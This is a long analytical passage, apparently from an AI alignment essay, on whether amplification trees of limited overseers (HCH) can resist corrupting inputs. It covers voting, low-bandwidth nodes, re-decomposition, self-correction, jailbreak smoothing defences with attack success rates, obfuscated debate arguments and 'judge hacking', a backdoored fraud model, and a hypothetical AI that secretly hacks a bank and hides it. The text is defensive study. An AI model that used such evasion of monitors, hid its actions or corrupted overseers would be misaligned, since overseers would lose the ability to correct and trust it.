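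All of this assumes that a single piece contains enough information to answer the question. Suppose the user asks when the bridge's architect was born, and some pages name the architect while others give that person's birth year. A copy that reads only one page can't answer. If each copy reads two pages, there are 45 possible pairs, and nine of them include the hostile page. If three honest pages give the name and three others give the year, nine pairs contain both facts and no hostile page, so the vote could end in a tie. If four honest pages gave each fact, the right answer would win by 16 votes to nine.

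The hostile page reaches more voters when each copy reads more pages. If every copy reads *g* of the ten pages, and every possible group of that size gets a vote, the hostile page reaches *g*/10 of the voters. At five pages per copy, that is half of them. This method therefore gives no guarantee for questions that require a reader to combine most of the evidence.

The guarantee also fails when one adversary writes the entire input, as when a hostile AI system writes an argument for the tree to judge. Each node may read a piece that is harmless by itself, but there are no honestly written pages to outweigh the attacker's. The tree's security then depends on the nodes' own precautions, as in the three test cases, and nobody has a comparable proof that those precautions work.

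### Trials with people

Christiano pointed out that experiments could begin without advanced AI, since a person can play the part of each node. He suggested first testing whether decisions made through meta-execution are at least as good as decisions made directly. A second experiment would directly test the defence against magic phrases. Experimenters would pick a simple idea and check whether a person could make decisions through meta-execution without ever encountering it, even when someone else was writing inputs designed to bring it up.

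He had already tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. The experience made him considerably more optimistic about his claims, though he was still unsure whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming in the near term. He reported these as impressions and gave no results from testing the method against attacks.

Ought ran experiments on factored cognition, its name for solving problems through many people who each see little of the whole. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought's researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Participants could sometimes expose an argument for a false claim by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. The researchers considered the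 method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

This tested whether people could detect misleading arguments from small pieces, which is part of what security amplification needs. But the arguments were short, and nothing in them was likely to turn a participant against the group. A failure in a small trial also would not settle whether decomposition works at scale, because a handful of people with a few minutes each may fail to solve a hard textbook exercise that thousands of nodes could solve. A test of resistance to attack could be much smaller than a test of problem-solving at scale. It would need one known weakness, a person trying to trigger it, and a comparison between participants who read the whole text and participants who read it in pieces.

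## Does restricting what each node may read make it safe?

Meta-execution splits a text into mostly small pieces, but it doesn't stop a node from opening one that turns out to be long or strange. In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), Christiano therefore proposed that each node read only inputs from a finite set small enough for people to check in advance. William Saunders, who analysed the proposal that year, called such a node a low-bandwidth overseer. The limit covers both the question a node receives and the replies to its own sub-questions, and everything else stays behind labels that the node does not open.

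This would greatly reduce what we have to assume about the human. Hugh would only need to behave well on each input in a known list, rather than resist every argument or threat that anyone could write. People could test his behavior on those inputs.

Christiano's argument uses his measure of complexity, which is higher for rarer questions. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 40 bits, and a group can break every question into pieces of 27 bits or less. A 40-bit attack on the group then reaches individual nodes as pieces too simple to corrupt them, so an attacker needs a more complex attack. Building a group out of such groups should increase the required complexity again. But if a 20-bit attack on one person exists, the argument fails at its first step, because a node can read the whole attack.

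### How much a node could read

Christiano asked how many random questions someone would have to draw before finding one that corrupted a careful person, such as an AI researcher whose colleagues had briefed them on every problem they could think of. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 draws would contain no such question, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He didn't know where between those numbers the first one would appear.

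A limit on complexity is also a limit on the size of the set. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 100 million questions can each have a probability of at least 1 in 100 million. Those are the questions of up to about 27 bits, while 10^30 corresponds to about 100 bits. Saunders translated the two figures into familiar kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Set of about 10^8 | Set of about 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
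| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

A set of a given size can cover longer sentences in typical English because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it. Saunders's figures imply about six options per word, which may be too low. With 32 options per word, a set of 10^8 would cover only sentences of about five words. "When did [a] happen?" would still fit, but most users' questions would not, so even the root would have to work with labels.

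### A table in place of the person

If the set of inputs is finite, someone could record Hugh's reply to each one and have a computer look the replies up. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that repeated lookups in such a table could perform a task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth humans could. At 100 bytes per reply, a table of 100 million replies would take up ten gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

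Christiano accepted this picture. If enough copies of the restricted node could together become arbitrarily clever, using one table repeatedly would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. He called the questions in such a table a core for reasoning, and thought that finding a small one would require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification worked well, he thought it was about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understood or a messy one learned from humans.

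A lookup table makes random failures permanent. In an ordinary tree, if one copy of Hugh fails at random, the next copy to get the same question will probably answer it well. If Hugh fails while filling in the table, every lookup of that entry returns his corrupted reply. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10,000 of the 100 million entries would be corrupted, and an adversary who found one could write inputs that lead the tree to it.

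The remedy is to vote while building the table. Asking Hugh each question on three different days and storing the majority reply would leave about three corrupted entries, and asking on five days would probably leave none. Like any vote, this works only if his sound replies match.

### What checking would involve

At one minute per entry and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 833 years to go through the 10^8 entries, so a thousand people could finish in ten months. For 10^30 entries, even a computer that tested a trillion every second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

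Christiano proposed a faster test, in which red teams (people who deliberately look for weaknesses) would search for attacks. He estimated that ten people each making up a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, so 100 million questions would take them 50 years. But he suspected that even slight effort to find attacks would turn them up 10 to 1,000 times as often as random drawing, which would cut the 50 years to between five years and 18 days. He would have been surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer, and if it did, he thought people could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

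A search of this kind proves less than a complete check. In 100 million random draws, a question with a probability of 1 in 100 million has only a 63 per cent chance of coming up. Spot checks of the finished table can also miss corrupted entries, and an adversary needs only one. If checkers examined a million entries at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the whole table had no more than about 300 corrupted entries.

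Even a complete check works only if the checkers can recognise a corrupted reply. They read the same inputs as Hugh, so an input that corrupts most people could corrupt them too. Small inputs help, since two words leave little room for a threat or a clever argument. The checkers have to confirm that no input makes Hugh stop trying to help, which is harder to see from a single reply than whether the reply is correct. They can accept incorrect replies, because a benign node may make mistakes.

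A model distilled to imitate Hugh may misbehave on an input he handles well, but if the set of possible inputs is finite, testers can try them all. At one second per input, a thousand machines could test 100 million inputs in about 28 hours. Exhaustive testing works only for a model that imitates a single restricted node. Later models imitate whole trees and take in much larger messages, so their builders need other ways to make sure they behave well on unusual inputs.

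### Counting everything a node has read

Christiano defined an attack as a sequence of messages, so the limit has to cover everything a node has read. Suppose each message comes from a checked set of 10^8 messages. A node that reads four messages, one question and three replies, has 10^32 possible histories, which is a hundred times the number he considered unsafe. Checking messages one at a time would miss a reply that is harmless alone but corrupts someone who has just read a particular question.

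Each node in the earlier tree consults ten copies, so it reads eleven messages, its own question and ten replies. To keep the number of possible histories below 10^8, each message could have at most five possible values. If the replies were all yes or no instead, they would form 1,024 combinations, and the node could receive about 98,000 different questions.

Another option is to use a fresh copy for every step. One copy reads a reply and writes a short note on the progress so far, and the next copy reads only that note and the next reply. With 10,000 possible notes and 10,000 possible replies, each copy again has 10^8 possible histories. The note then has to contain the node's plan for combining its ten answers, or refer to it by a label. A harmful idea could still pass from copy to copy in many short messages.

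### Knowledge that needs the whole input

These limits keep people from using many of their abilities, such as translating French, because the inputs are too small. Christiano called the result an impoverished overseer, able to answer only the billion most common queries, which is still ten times as many as he felt safe about.

Christiano was more hopeful about recognising images. He had played three rounds of a game where two people argue before a judge about what an image shows. One player might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim that two lines meet at 60 degrees. If the players end up disagreeing on a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, and that a tree could follow the same claims in the other direction, from pixels up to the cat.

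A commenter objected that this works only if people can explain what separates the categories. Most of us can tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without being able to say what the difference is, and in such cases the honest player has no simpler claim to offer as support.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai (2018) argued that limiting nodes to small inputs would also take away the abilities that make them safe. To break down a request properly, a person has to understand it, be trying to help, and know how to do the work. Christiano had discussed the loss of practical skill, but Dai thought people would also lose much of their understanding and corrigibility, because these too depend on knowledge they can't put into words.

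Restricting what nodes read worsens their understanding, because many sentences have more than one meaning and someone with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to clear a client's file before Friday. Someone who knows the office would know the manager wants the outstanding work finished. A node that reads only "clear [a] before [b]" may delete the file without suspecting another meaning.

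To show the effect on corrigibility, Dai described what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He interprets the request using everything he knows about the user and about people in general. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He could not fully explain how he does any of this. A person working on tiny pieces would have to do without most of it, and Dai expected such a node to be literal-minded, with little common sense about what users want.

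### Can the tree learn what its nodes have lost?

Christiano suggested that the tree could make up for the lost translation skill by learning from outside sources, including human experts, and storing what it learned for later use. The tree would still have to weigh each source's benefits against its risks, but he thought this approach might at least separate that problem from the problem of training the nodes.

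Suppose a human translates a letter for the tree. The translator reads the whole letter and may fall for a trick in it, but the nodes read the translation only through their usual small inputs. The trick therefore can't corrupt the nodes directly, and training doesn't copy the translator's weakness into them, though they may still believe a false translation.

Dai objected that if the restricted nodes do little more than follow literal instructions, it's unclear why anyone should use them to learn from outside sources when an ordinary machine-learning system could do so directly. Dai also argued that outside experts present the same dilemma as Hugh, because large pieces of text may corrupt them while small pieces leave out knowledge the tree needs.

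The dilemma is worse for corrigibility than for translation. A bad translator mistranslates some letters, and a second translator may expose the errors. But a tree that has learned a corrupted idea of helpfulness will use that idea to decide which sources to trust and which corrections to accept.

In the discussion under Dai's post, Saunders pointed out that the limit applies only while the tree is running. Before that, AI safety researchers could train the person at length, test them with questions likely to cause mistakes, and write a manual on how to divide tasks without causing harm. This would help with any knowledge the researchers can write down. Dai replied that such training would amount to giving the person an algorithm to carry out by hand, and asked why not just program it into a computer. Christiano answered that people can express much more than a hand-written program can, even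 on small inputs. He thought it mattered more that amplification and distillation might make a procedure fast enough to compete, even if it was far too slow to run directly.

The tree could also learn from its mistakes. Saunders imagined a tree that does not know vases can break. It breaks one, receives negative feedback and adds the fact to a database, where a node can find it the next time a task involves a vase. Dai asked about subtler errors, such as choosing the wrong meaning of an ambiguous sentence. That choice might depend on two enormous subtrees, one for each meaning, with no obvious way to find the faulty part.

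Saunders suggested starting from the correct final answer and working backward, asking at each node which sub-answer would have to change. Christiano didn't expect to fix errors this way. He would instead add the failure to the stored experience and rely on the process that uses that experience to make decisions. That seems enough for facts about vases, but Dai had asked how a tree of restricted nodes would learn a skill that no one can state as a fact.

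### Is a misunderstanding a failure of corrigibility?

Christiano also disputed whether the errors that worried Dai were failures of corrigibility. In Dai's example, he asks an AI system to make some money, and it hacks into his bank undetectably because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence and expected a competent system to avoid it. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it, or if it cut back the usual ways of keeping people informed.

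His plan was first to avoid incorrigible behaviour reliably, and then to find out whether doing so makes smaller errors tend to correct themselves. Finally, the system would have to be competent enough for that correction to work. He thought Dai's objection mattered mainly for this last step.

The distinction is reasonable, but keeping people informed also takes understanding. A literal-minded node told to report everything important might send the user a 10,000-line log in which one line mentions the bank. The node didn't hide anything on purpose, but the user is unlikely to find that line and step in.

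Christiano argued that a system needs little sophistication to notice when a decision is serious, because simple arguments about irreversibility and resource use cover most cases. A restricted node can read a question as short as "Is [a] reversible?", but another node has to answer it, and a literal-minded one might report that returning the money would reverse the theft. Christiano's reply therefore works best if noticing when to ask the user takes much less understanding than knowing what the user wants. That is plausible for large, obvious risks, but nobody has tested it with nodes this limited.

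Dai accepted that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and added a note to his post. He pointed out that Christiano's published description had included helping users make better decisions and clarify their preferences, which seems to require understanding them well. Christiano called the post a reasonable response to his public writing and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his current view. Commenting on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that if corrigibility is a useful concept, nobody had yet defined it precisely or found a training method that they believed would ensure it. This makes the finite set harder to check, because the people checking it need to know what they are looking for.

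In a comment, Saunders framed the dispute in terms of two properties. A system has intent corrigibility if it never works toward a bad outcome on purpose, and consequence corrigibility if its actions leave people in control. Nodes that read very little might have intent corrigibility but be too incompetent to have consequence corrigibility, while nodes that read more might be competent but easier to corrupt. Saunders left open whether letting nodes read some intermediate amount would provide enough of both properties.

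### Two proposals with different strengths

Saunders warned that people could become overconfident about Christiano's approach by confusing two versions of it. In one, a high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and may read as much of the input as time allows. Saunders had mostly been thinking of this version until then, and Ought's trials with human participants probably fall under it.

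High-bandwidth nodes use human common sense and produce solutions that people can understand. Builders could try some form of the scheme now, without first settling hard philosophical questions. But one node that reads a corrupting input can spread it to others, and each extra node adds to the risk.

Low-bandwidth nodes might avoid that weakness, but only after researchers have solved several hard problems. They would have to learn to divide tasks into tiny pieces that keep both the skill and the good intentions of the whole. They would also have to define corrigibility clearly and understand how people settle difficult philosophical questions well enough to reproduce the process with table lookups. A high-bandwidth node might handle some of these problems as they came up.

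Saunders thinks that in the low-bandwidth version, humans must first work out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learns that explicit method, so the AI is no longer learning to reason from humans. A commenter replied that people who divide a problem into 15-minute tasks also have to reason explicitly, and that someone who works through a mathematical problem step by step is still reasoning like a human. The difference may therefore be one of degree, though it is large when each node reads two words.

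Saunders concluded that people judging the approach should not assume it has both the common sense of high-bandwidth nodes and the security of low-bandwidth ones, and he became more nervous about whether it would work. He believed Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to succeed, though Dai recalled in a later discussion that Christiano was still evenly divided between the two. Another participant doubted that low-bandwidth nodes could compete with other AI systems and preferred to filter out strange inputs.

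The two versions could also be used in sequence. One commenter on Saunders's analysis suggested that a high-bandwidth tree could design the small core, or even oversee a low-bandwidth tree, if unaided humans were not clever enough to. Another objected that a corrupted tree might design a core that corrupts the people who check it.

A third commenter answered that a smaller tree might be enough for the design work. If each node had a 1 in 10^17 chance of failing at random, a tree of 10^20 nodes would almost certainly contain a corrupted one, while a tree of 10^15 would have a 1 per cent chance. The smaller tree's builders would also choose the question and the reading material themselves, giving an adversary less opportunity to plant an attack.

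## Can answering a question by a second route expose or correct a corrupted answer?

Voting gives every copy the same question, so wording that corrupts one copy will probably corrupt the others. Re-decomposition means answering the question again through different sub-questions and comparing the two results. Nodes on the second route read different text, so they may never encounter whatever corrupted a node on the first.

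In the solubility example, the tree found that a litre of water dissolves 2,000 grams of sugar and 360 of salt, a ratio of about 5.6. A second route could be to find how much water dissolves a kilogram of each. Sugar needs half a litre and salt about 2.8 litres, which again gives 5.6. If a corrupted node on the first route replies "360" instead of "36", salt comes out 1.8 times as soluble as sugar, which contradicts the result of the second route.

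When a question has one right answer, a contradiction between two routes proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Here the root can trace the error to the figure for salt, because the routes agree about sugar but the second implies that a litre of water dissolves about 360 grams of salt, not 3,600. The root can then ask fresh copies about salt, or try a third route, such as the percentage of salt in saturated brine. Tracing an error is harder when the routes share no intermediate results. If the root judges a plan by its costs on one route and by how similar plans turned out on another, it has little idea where to look when the answers conflict.

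Agreement between two routes is stronger evidence for some questions than for others, and it also depends on what the routes share. Suppose each route is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong routes always agree, so about 1.2 per cent of the agreed answers are wrong. On a numerical question where two wrong routes match only one time in 20, that share falls to about 0.06 per cent. But if a shared fault makes both routes give the same wrong answer 2 per cent of the time, about 2.5 per cent of the agreed answers are wrong, and adding more routes with that fault doesn't help. Corrupted nodes on separate routes can also deliberately give the same wrong answer, as they can in a vote.

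Two routes may rely on the same faulty handbook or misread the question in the same way. For example, if the user meant boiling water, all the routes above agree on the wrong answer, because sugar is about 12 times as soluble as salt near boiling point. The original question is another shared weak point if one node reads it, chooses both sets of sub-questions and compares the results. A question that corrupts this node can make it choose two bad routes or ignore a contradiction.

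### Programs that correct themselves

For some mathematical functions, a second route can correct an error as well as expose it. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) shows how to use a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on any input with high probability. The method uses only the program and some easy arithmetic.

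The simplest case is a linear function, for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). Suppose a program *P* should multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. It always does this correctly except on the input 30, where it returns 55 instead of 10. Running it on 30 again gives 55 every time, so voting is useless. Instead, we can pick a random number *r* from 0 to 99 and calculate

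*P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*)

keeping only the last two digits throughout. If *r* is 48, the program receives 78 and 48 and correctly returns 46 and 36. The difference is 10, the right answer for 30, and the program never had to process 30 itself.

Let *d* be the fraction of inputs on which *P* is wrong. Since *r* is equally likely to be any number, *P*(*r*) is wrong with probability *d*. *P*(*x* + *r*) is also wrong with probability *d*, because each value of *x* + *r* comes from exactly one value of *r*. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore at most 2*d* for every *x*. In the example, *d* is 1 per cent, and when *x* is 30 the method fails for two of the 100 values of *r*, 0 and 30.

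Repeating the calculation with a fresh *r* each time makes it far more reliable. A majority of five tries is wrong only if at least three of them fail, which happens with probability at most

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000. Nine tries bring the risk below 1 in 2 million. The method works whenever *d* is below a quarter, because each try is then right more than half the time. MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a set of lecture notes, starts from a program that is wrong on at most one input in eight.

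Security amplification aims for this kind of guarantee, which turns a system that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability. An adversary who knows that *P* fails on 30 gains nothing by submitting 30. This holds even if the adversary chose which inputs *P* gets wrong, as long as there are few of them and they were fixed before *r* was chosen.

The random shift also hides the original question. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes how a weak device could use this kind of method to keep its input private. The device sends the two shifted questions to two powerful machines that don't communicate, and neither can work out the input. In a tree, a corrupted node that saw only 48 would not know which question its lie would affect. A node that saw both 78 and 48 could find out by subtracting one from the other.

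This requires knowing that *P* is mostly right. Warmbrand (2003) warns in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that a second program used to check *P* may contain the same mistake, which Knight and Leveson's students showed can happen. The alternative is to run *P* on many random pairs and check that *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) equals *P*(*x* + *y*). But a program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would pass this check every time, so the tester also needs a fact about the right answers, such as that raising the input by 1 must raise the output by 7.

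A function can do moderately well on the pair check and still be far from linear. The MIT notes give an example that passes seven-ninths of the checks but differs from every linear function on at least two-thirds of inputs. Similarly, the routes in a tree could agree fairly often even if many of its answers are corrupted.

### Why human judgement has no known equivalent

The general property behind self-correction is random self-reducibility. A function has it if

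*f*(*x*) = *p*(*x*, *r*, *f*(*u*₁), ..., *f*(*u*ₖ))

where *p* is an easy calculation and each new input *u* is computed from *x* and *r*. Taken alone, each *u* must be equally likely to be any possible input. In the linear case, the new inputs are *x* + *r* and *r*, and *p* subtracts one answer from the other.

For a question such as "Is this plan safe?", nobody knows an equation that connects the right answer to the answers for randomly chosen plans. Sub-questions that help judge a plan must be about that plan, so whoever wrote it keeps some influence over what the nodes read. Christiano's measure of complexity has a much weaker requirement, that each sub-question be more common than the question it came from. This may reduce the attacker's influence at each step but doesn't remove it.

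The known cases are all very unlike human judgement. According to Erata and colleagues, experts had derived these reductions by hand for more than 40 years. Their automated search found reductions for 64 of 80 test functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. Many more may exist, but the test functions were ones such as logarithms and cosines, for which exact equations are already known.

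*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to machine-learning models from an untrusted supplier. In one example, a tax authority buys a model that detects fraud with 90 per cent accuracy, but the supplier has secretly designed it to clear certain people. The paper proves that a buyer can remove such a backdoor without finding it if the right answers nearly follow a suitable pattern. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees.

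These proofs assume that the truth the model is supposed to predict has structure, not that the model is honest. To apply them to HCH, the right answers to practical and moral questions would need to have a simple, known structure, which seems too much to hope for. But some sub-questions in a tree are arithmetic, and the method could work for those as it stands.

### Rewording the question at random

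A program can't randomise a question about a plan by adding a random number to it, but it can change the wording at random. Several defences against jailbreaks do this and then take a vote among the model's responses. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to help with harmful requests it would normally refuse. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Other versions paraphrase, summarise or translate the prompt. Meta-execution randomises the wording of the nodes' own messages for a similar purpose.

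SmoothLLM works best against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), some jailbreaks end in a machine-generated string, and changing a small percentage of its characters often cuts their success rate by more than a factor of ten. SmoothLLM has a proof covering attacks that always fail after a certain number of character changes. But *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that this condition rarely holds in practice and proposed a probabilistic version based on measured success rates.

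Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a more general condition. Let *a* be the probability that the model refuses a randomly altered copy of a harmful prompt, *N* the number of copies, and *t* the chance of failure that the builder will accept. The vote meets this target if

*a* ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/*t*) / 2*N*)

For a 1 per cent chance of failure, *a* must be at least 98 per cent with ten copies and 65 per cent with a hundred. The formula overestimates the requirement, since an exact calculation for ten copies gives about 78 per cent. However many copies vote, the formula requires the model to refuse more than half of them. Rewording therefore helps only if it turns a prompt that fools the model into copies that mostly don't. A builder can measure *a* only for known attacks.

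Goldwasser and colleagues identify a deeper difference from self-correction. Defences of this kind query the model on inputs close to the original, and someone who controls the model can corrupt its answers to all of those inputs without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Self-correction instead queries random inputs, which may be nowhere near the original. Closeness is easy to define for images, because a program can produce close inputs by adding random noise to the pixels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes finding a suitable equivalent for text as an open problem.

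Lin and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which an automated attacker directly targeted each defended model. The figures below are the percentages of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. The column with no defence gives the ordinary attack's success rate for comparison.

| Model | No defence | Random characters (SmoothLLM) | Rewording | Random changes, then rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
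| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 60% | 28% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56% | 40% | 22% | 16% |

In the last two columns, a small trained network chose how to reword each prompt. Choosing at random did clearly worse, and the attack succeeded 48 per cent of the time against reworded prompts on Vicuna. The defences helped on every model, but attacks still succeeded 2 to 22 per cent of the time, which is far too often for a tree of 11,111 nodes. The models are also small or old, and Lin and colleagues tested their method against only one kind of adaptive attack.

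Altering the prompt can also worsen answers to harmless requests. On an instruction-following test, SmoothLLM lowered GPT-3.5's score from 63 to 44 per cent, while the combined method lowered it only to 61 per cent.

Attacks that work through their meaning are much harder to stop this way. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 fluent prompts, such as role-playing scenarios, on six open models. The attacks succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time with no defence, 15.2 per cent with SmoothLLM and 16 per cent with rewording. Four of the models refused every prompt when undefended, so the averages depend mainly on the other two. On Microsoft's Phi-4, one of those two, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24 to 38 per cent. Most of the prompts came from public sources, and none targeted a particular defence, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

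Adding more copies doesn't stop attacks from succeeding. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested rewording and voting on a model that reads both images and text. A suite of attacks succeeded 81 per cent of the time with five copies and 83 per cent with ten, a difference well within chance.

We should expect these results if the attack lies in the question's meaning, because a reworded question has to keep that meaning. In the linear example, the shift changes the input completely and subtraction then undoes the change, but nobody knows how to do that with a question in words. Re-decomposition can move further from the original text than a paraphrase does, so it is more likely to remove the attack. However, someone has to choose sub-questions that together answer the original question.

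### A wrong route that looks sound

Nodes that examine two contradictory routes may still be unable to find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found this problem when they tested debate, a method in which two players argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Many of the questions were physics problems. A dishonest player could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither player could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

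One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too hard to factor with known methods. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest player uses an established test to show that it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest player picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has none. At least one of those claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. Splitting each range further produces more and more claims, nearly all of them true.

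Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to fool a judge, who could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they had no clear way to distinguish these from honest arguments. They had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts to see whether those experts could find the flaws.

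They also gave a general recipe in formal logic. Someone defending a false claim *F* chooses a statement *A* that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. The defender then splits each of them into two further claims in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. A person who checks 100 of them at random will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and will then be unable to tell the argument from an honest one with 1,024 true claims.

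A reply under the post applied the problem to amplification, where the counterpart is a set of sub-questions that includes some the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree built on these sub-questions may reach the wrong answer and still look like a sound tree with the right one, unless someone unpacks the whole tree. This can happen without any corrupted nodes, but a corrupted node near the root could also choose such sub-questions on purpose.

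The problem also weakened the hope, based on earlier proofs, that debate could establish conclusions even when the full argument was exponentially long. Those proofs assumed players with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the players' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only arguments short enough for the players to write out in full.

One commenter suggested that the honest player could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this misleading kind. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may come from years of solving similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument a judge can follow. Later work has looked for better rules. The June 2025 post *Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed a new protocol, and a July 2026 research update reported that training models on debate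 games made their proposals more accurate but also led to "judge hacking".

Barnes and Christiano advised trusting an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least a tenth of its 1,024 supporting claims are false, checking 44 of them at random will expose a false one about 99 per cent of the time. If one false claim is enough to make the conclusion wrong, the same chance of finding it requires checking 1,014. A second route is therefore much more useful if it combines many separate pieces of evidence, such as the median of a hundred measurements, than if it is a chain of a hundred steps that must all be right.

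## How does corruption spread through a tree, and what contains it?

A corrupted node spoils the final answer only if its influence reaches the root. That influence can travel up the tree, because the node's parent reads its answer, or down, because the copies it consults read its sub-questions.

### Answers passed up

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when the upward path becomes dangerous. Suppose each node becomes corrupted by itself with probability *e*, and a corrupted node corrupts its parent with probability *q*. A node *d* levels below the root can corrupt the root only if the corruption passes upward *d* times in a row, which has probability *q*^*d*. If every node has *b* children, there are *b*^*d* nodes at that depth, and on average they send *e*(*bq*)^*d* corruptions to the root. For a tree of depth *D*, the total is

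*e* × (1 + *bq* + (*bq*)² + ... + (*bq*)^*D*)

When this number is small, it is close to the chance that the root ends up corrupted.

In a tree of depth 4 with ten children per node, if *q* is 0.05, then *bq* is 0.5 and the sum in brackets is 1.94, so the root is about twice as likely to be corrupted as a node working alone. If *q* is 0.2, then *bq* is 2 and the sum is 31. The table uses nodes that fail once in 10,000 times. The sum overstates large risks, because several corruptions may arrive together, so the table's figures come from calculating the probability one level at a time.

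| *q* | *bq* | Risk at the root, depth 4 | Risk at the root, depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.019% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.31% | 84% |
| 1 | 10 | 67% | almost 100% |

The threshold is *bq* = 1. When *bq* is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − *bq*), so extra levels add little risk. When *bq* is above 1, each new level multiplies the risk by about *bq* until corruption at the root becomes common. A corrupted node can pass corruption up to only one parent, but the number of nodes that could start it grows tenfold with every level. To offset that growth, parents have to resist more than nine in ten of the corrupted answers they read.

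Narrower trees are safer in this model. With four children per node and *q* still at 0.2, *bq* is 0.8. Such a tree needs seven levels below the root to have at least 10,000 nodes at the bottom, which makes 21,845 nodes in all. But its root is only 4.2 times as likely to fail as a single node, compared with 31 times for the wider tree.

The model uses the same *q* everywhere in the tree, which is probably too optimistic about the top. A node just below the root may be answering a broad question about strategy, and because its parent will expect a long argument, it has more room to influence that parent than a node that reports how much salt dissolves in water.

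### Questions passed down

A corrupted node usually gains little by corrupting its own children, because they report only to it and it already controls its own answer. A sound node that hands out harmful text without having read it can do much more damage. Suppose a node sends the same document to all ten of its children, the document corrupts nine readers in ten, and each corrupted child corrupts the parent with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

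1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.05)^10 ≈ 37 per cent

The parent fails more than a third of the time even though *bq* is only 0.5. The threshold offers no protection here because it depends on corruption starting rarely and independently, but these children all read the same document.

One defender of HCH argued, in a philosophical analysis of the problem, that dangerous questions could arise inside the tree as well as come from the user. A node might come across one during honest research, or start a process that actively looks for one. The difference is like that between picking library books at random and reading books recommended by someone who wants to convert you.

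The defender thought that persuasive ideologies were a manageable risk. Political and religious texts have made people abandon their old goals, but the known examples tend to be long, and a careful person in a working frame of mind can resist most of them. The defender found threats more worrying. Suppose a node checks its model of the world with a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. The program returns a valid proof that someone will simulate many copies of the node and torture them unless the node acts in a certain way. Even a level-headed person who had been warned about such threats might give in. Nobody has yet found a convincing one, but a large tree could explore many ideas that people have never considered.

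Unrestricted computer searches could turn up stranger text. There are more than 10^400 strings of 280 lower-case letters and spaces. Almost all are nonsense, but a few might change a reader's goals for reasons nobody understands. The defender thought it would be remarkable if people had already seen all the most powerful ones.

### Rules, short messages and monitors

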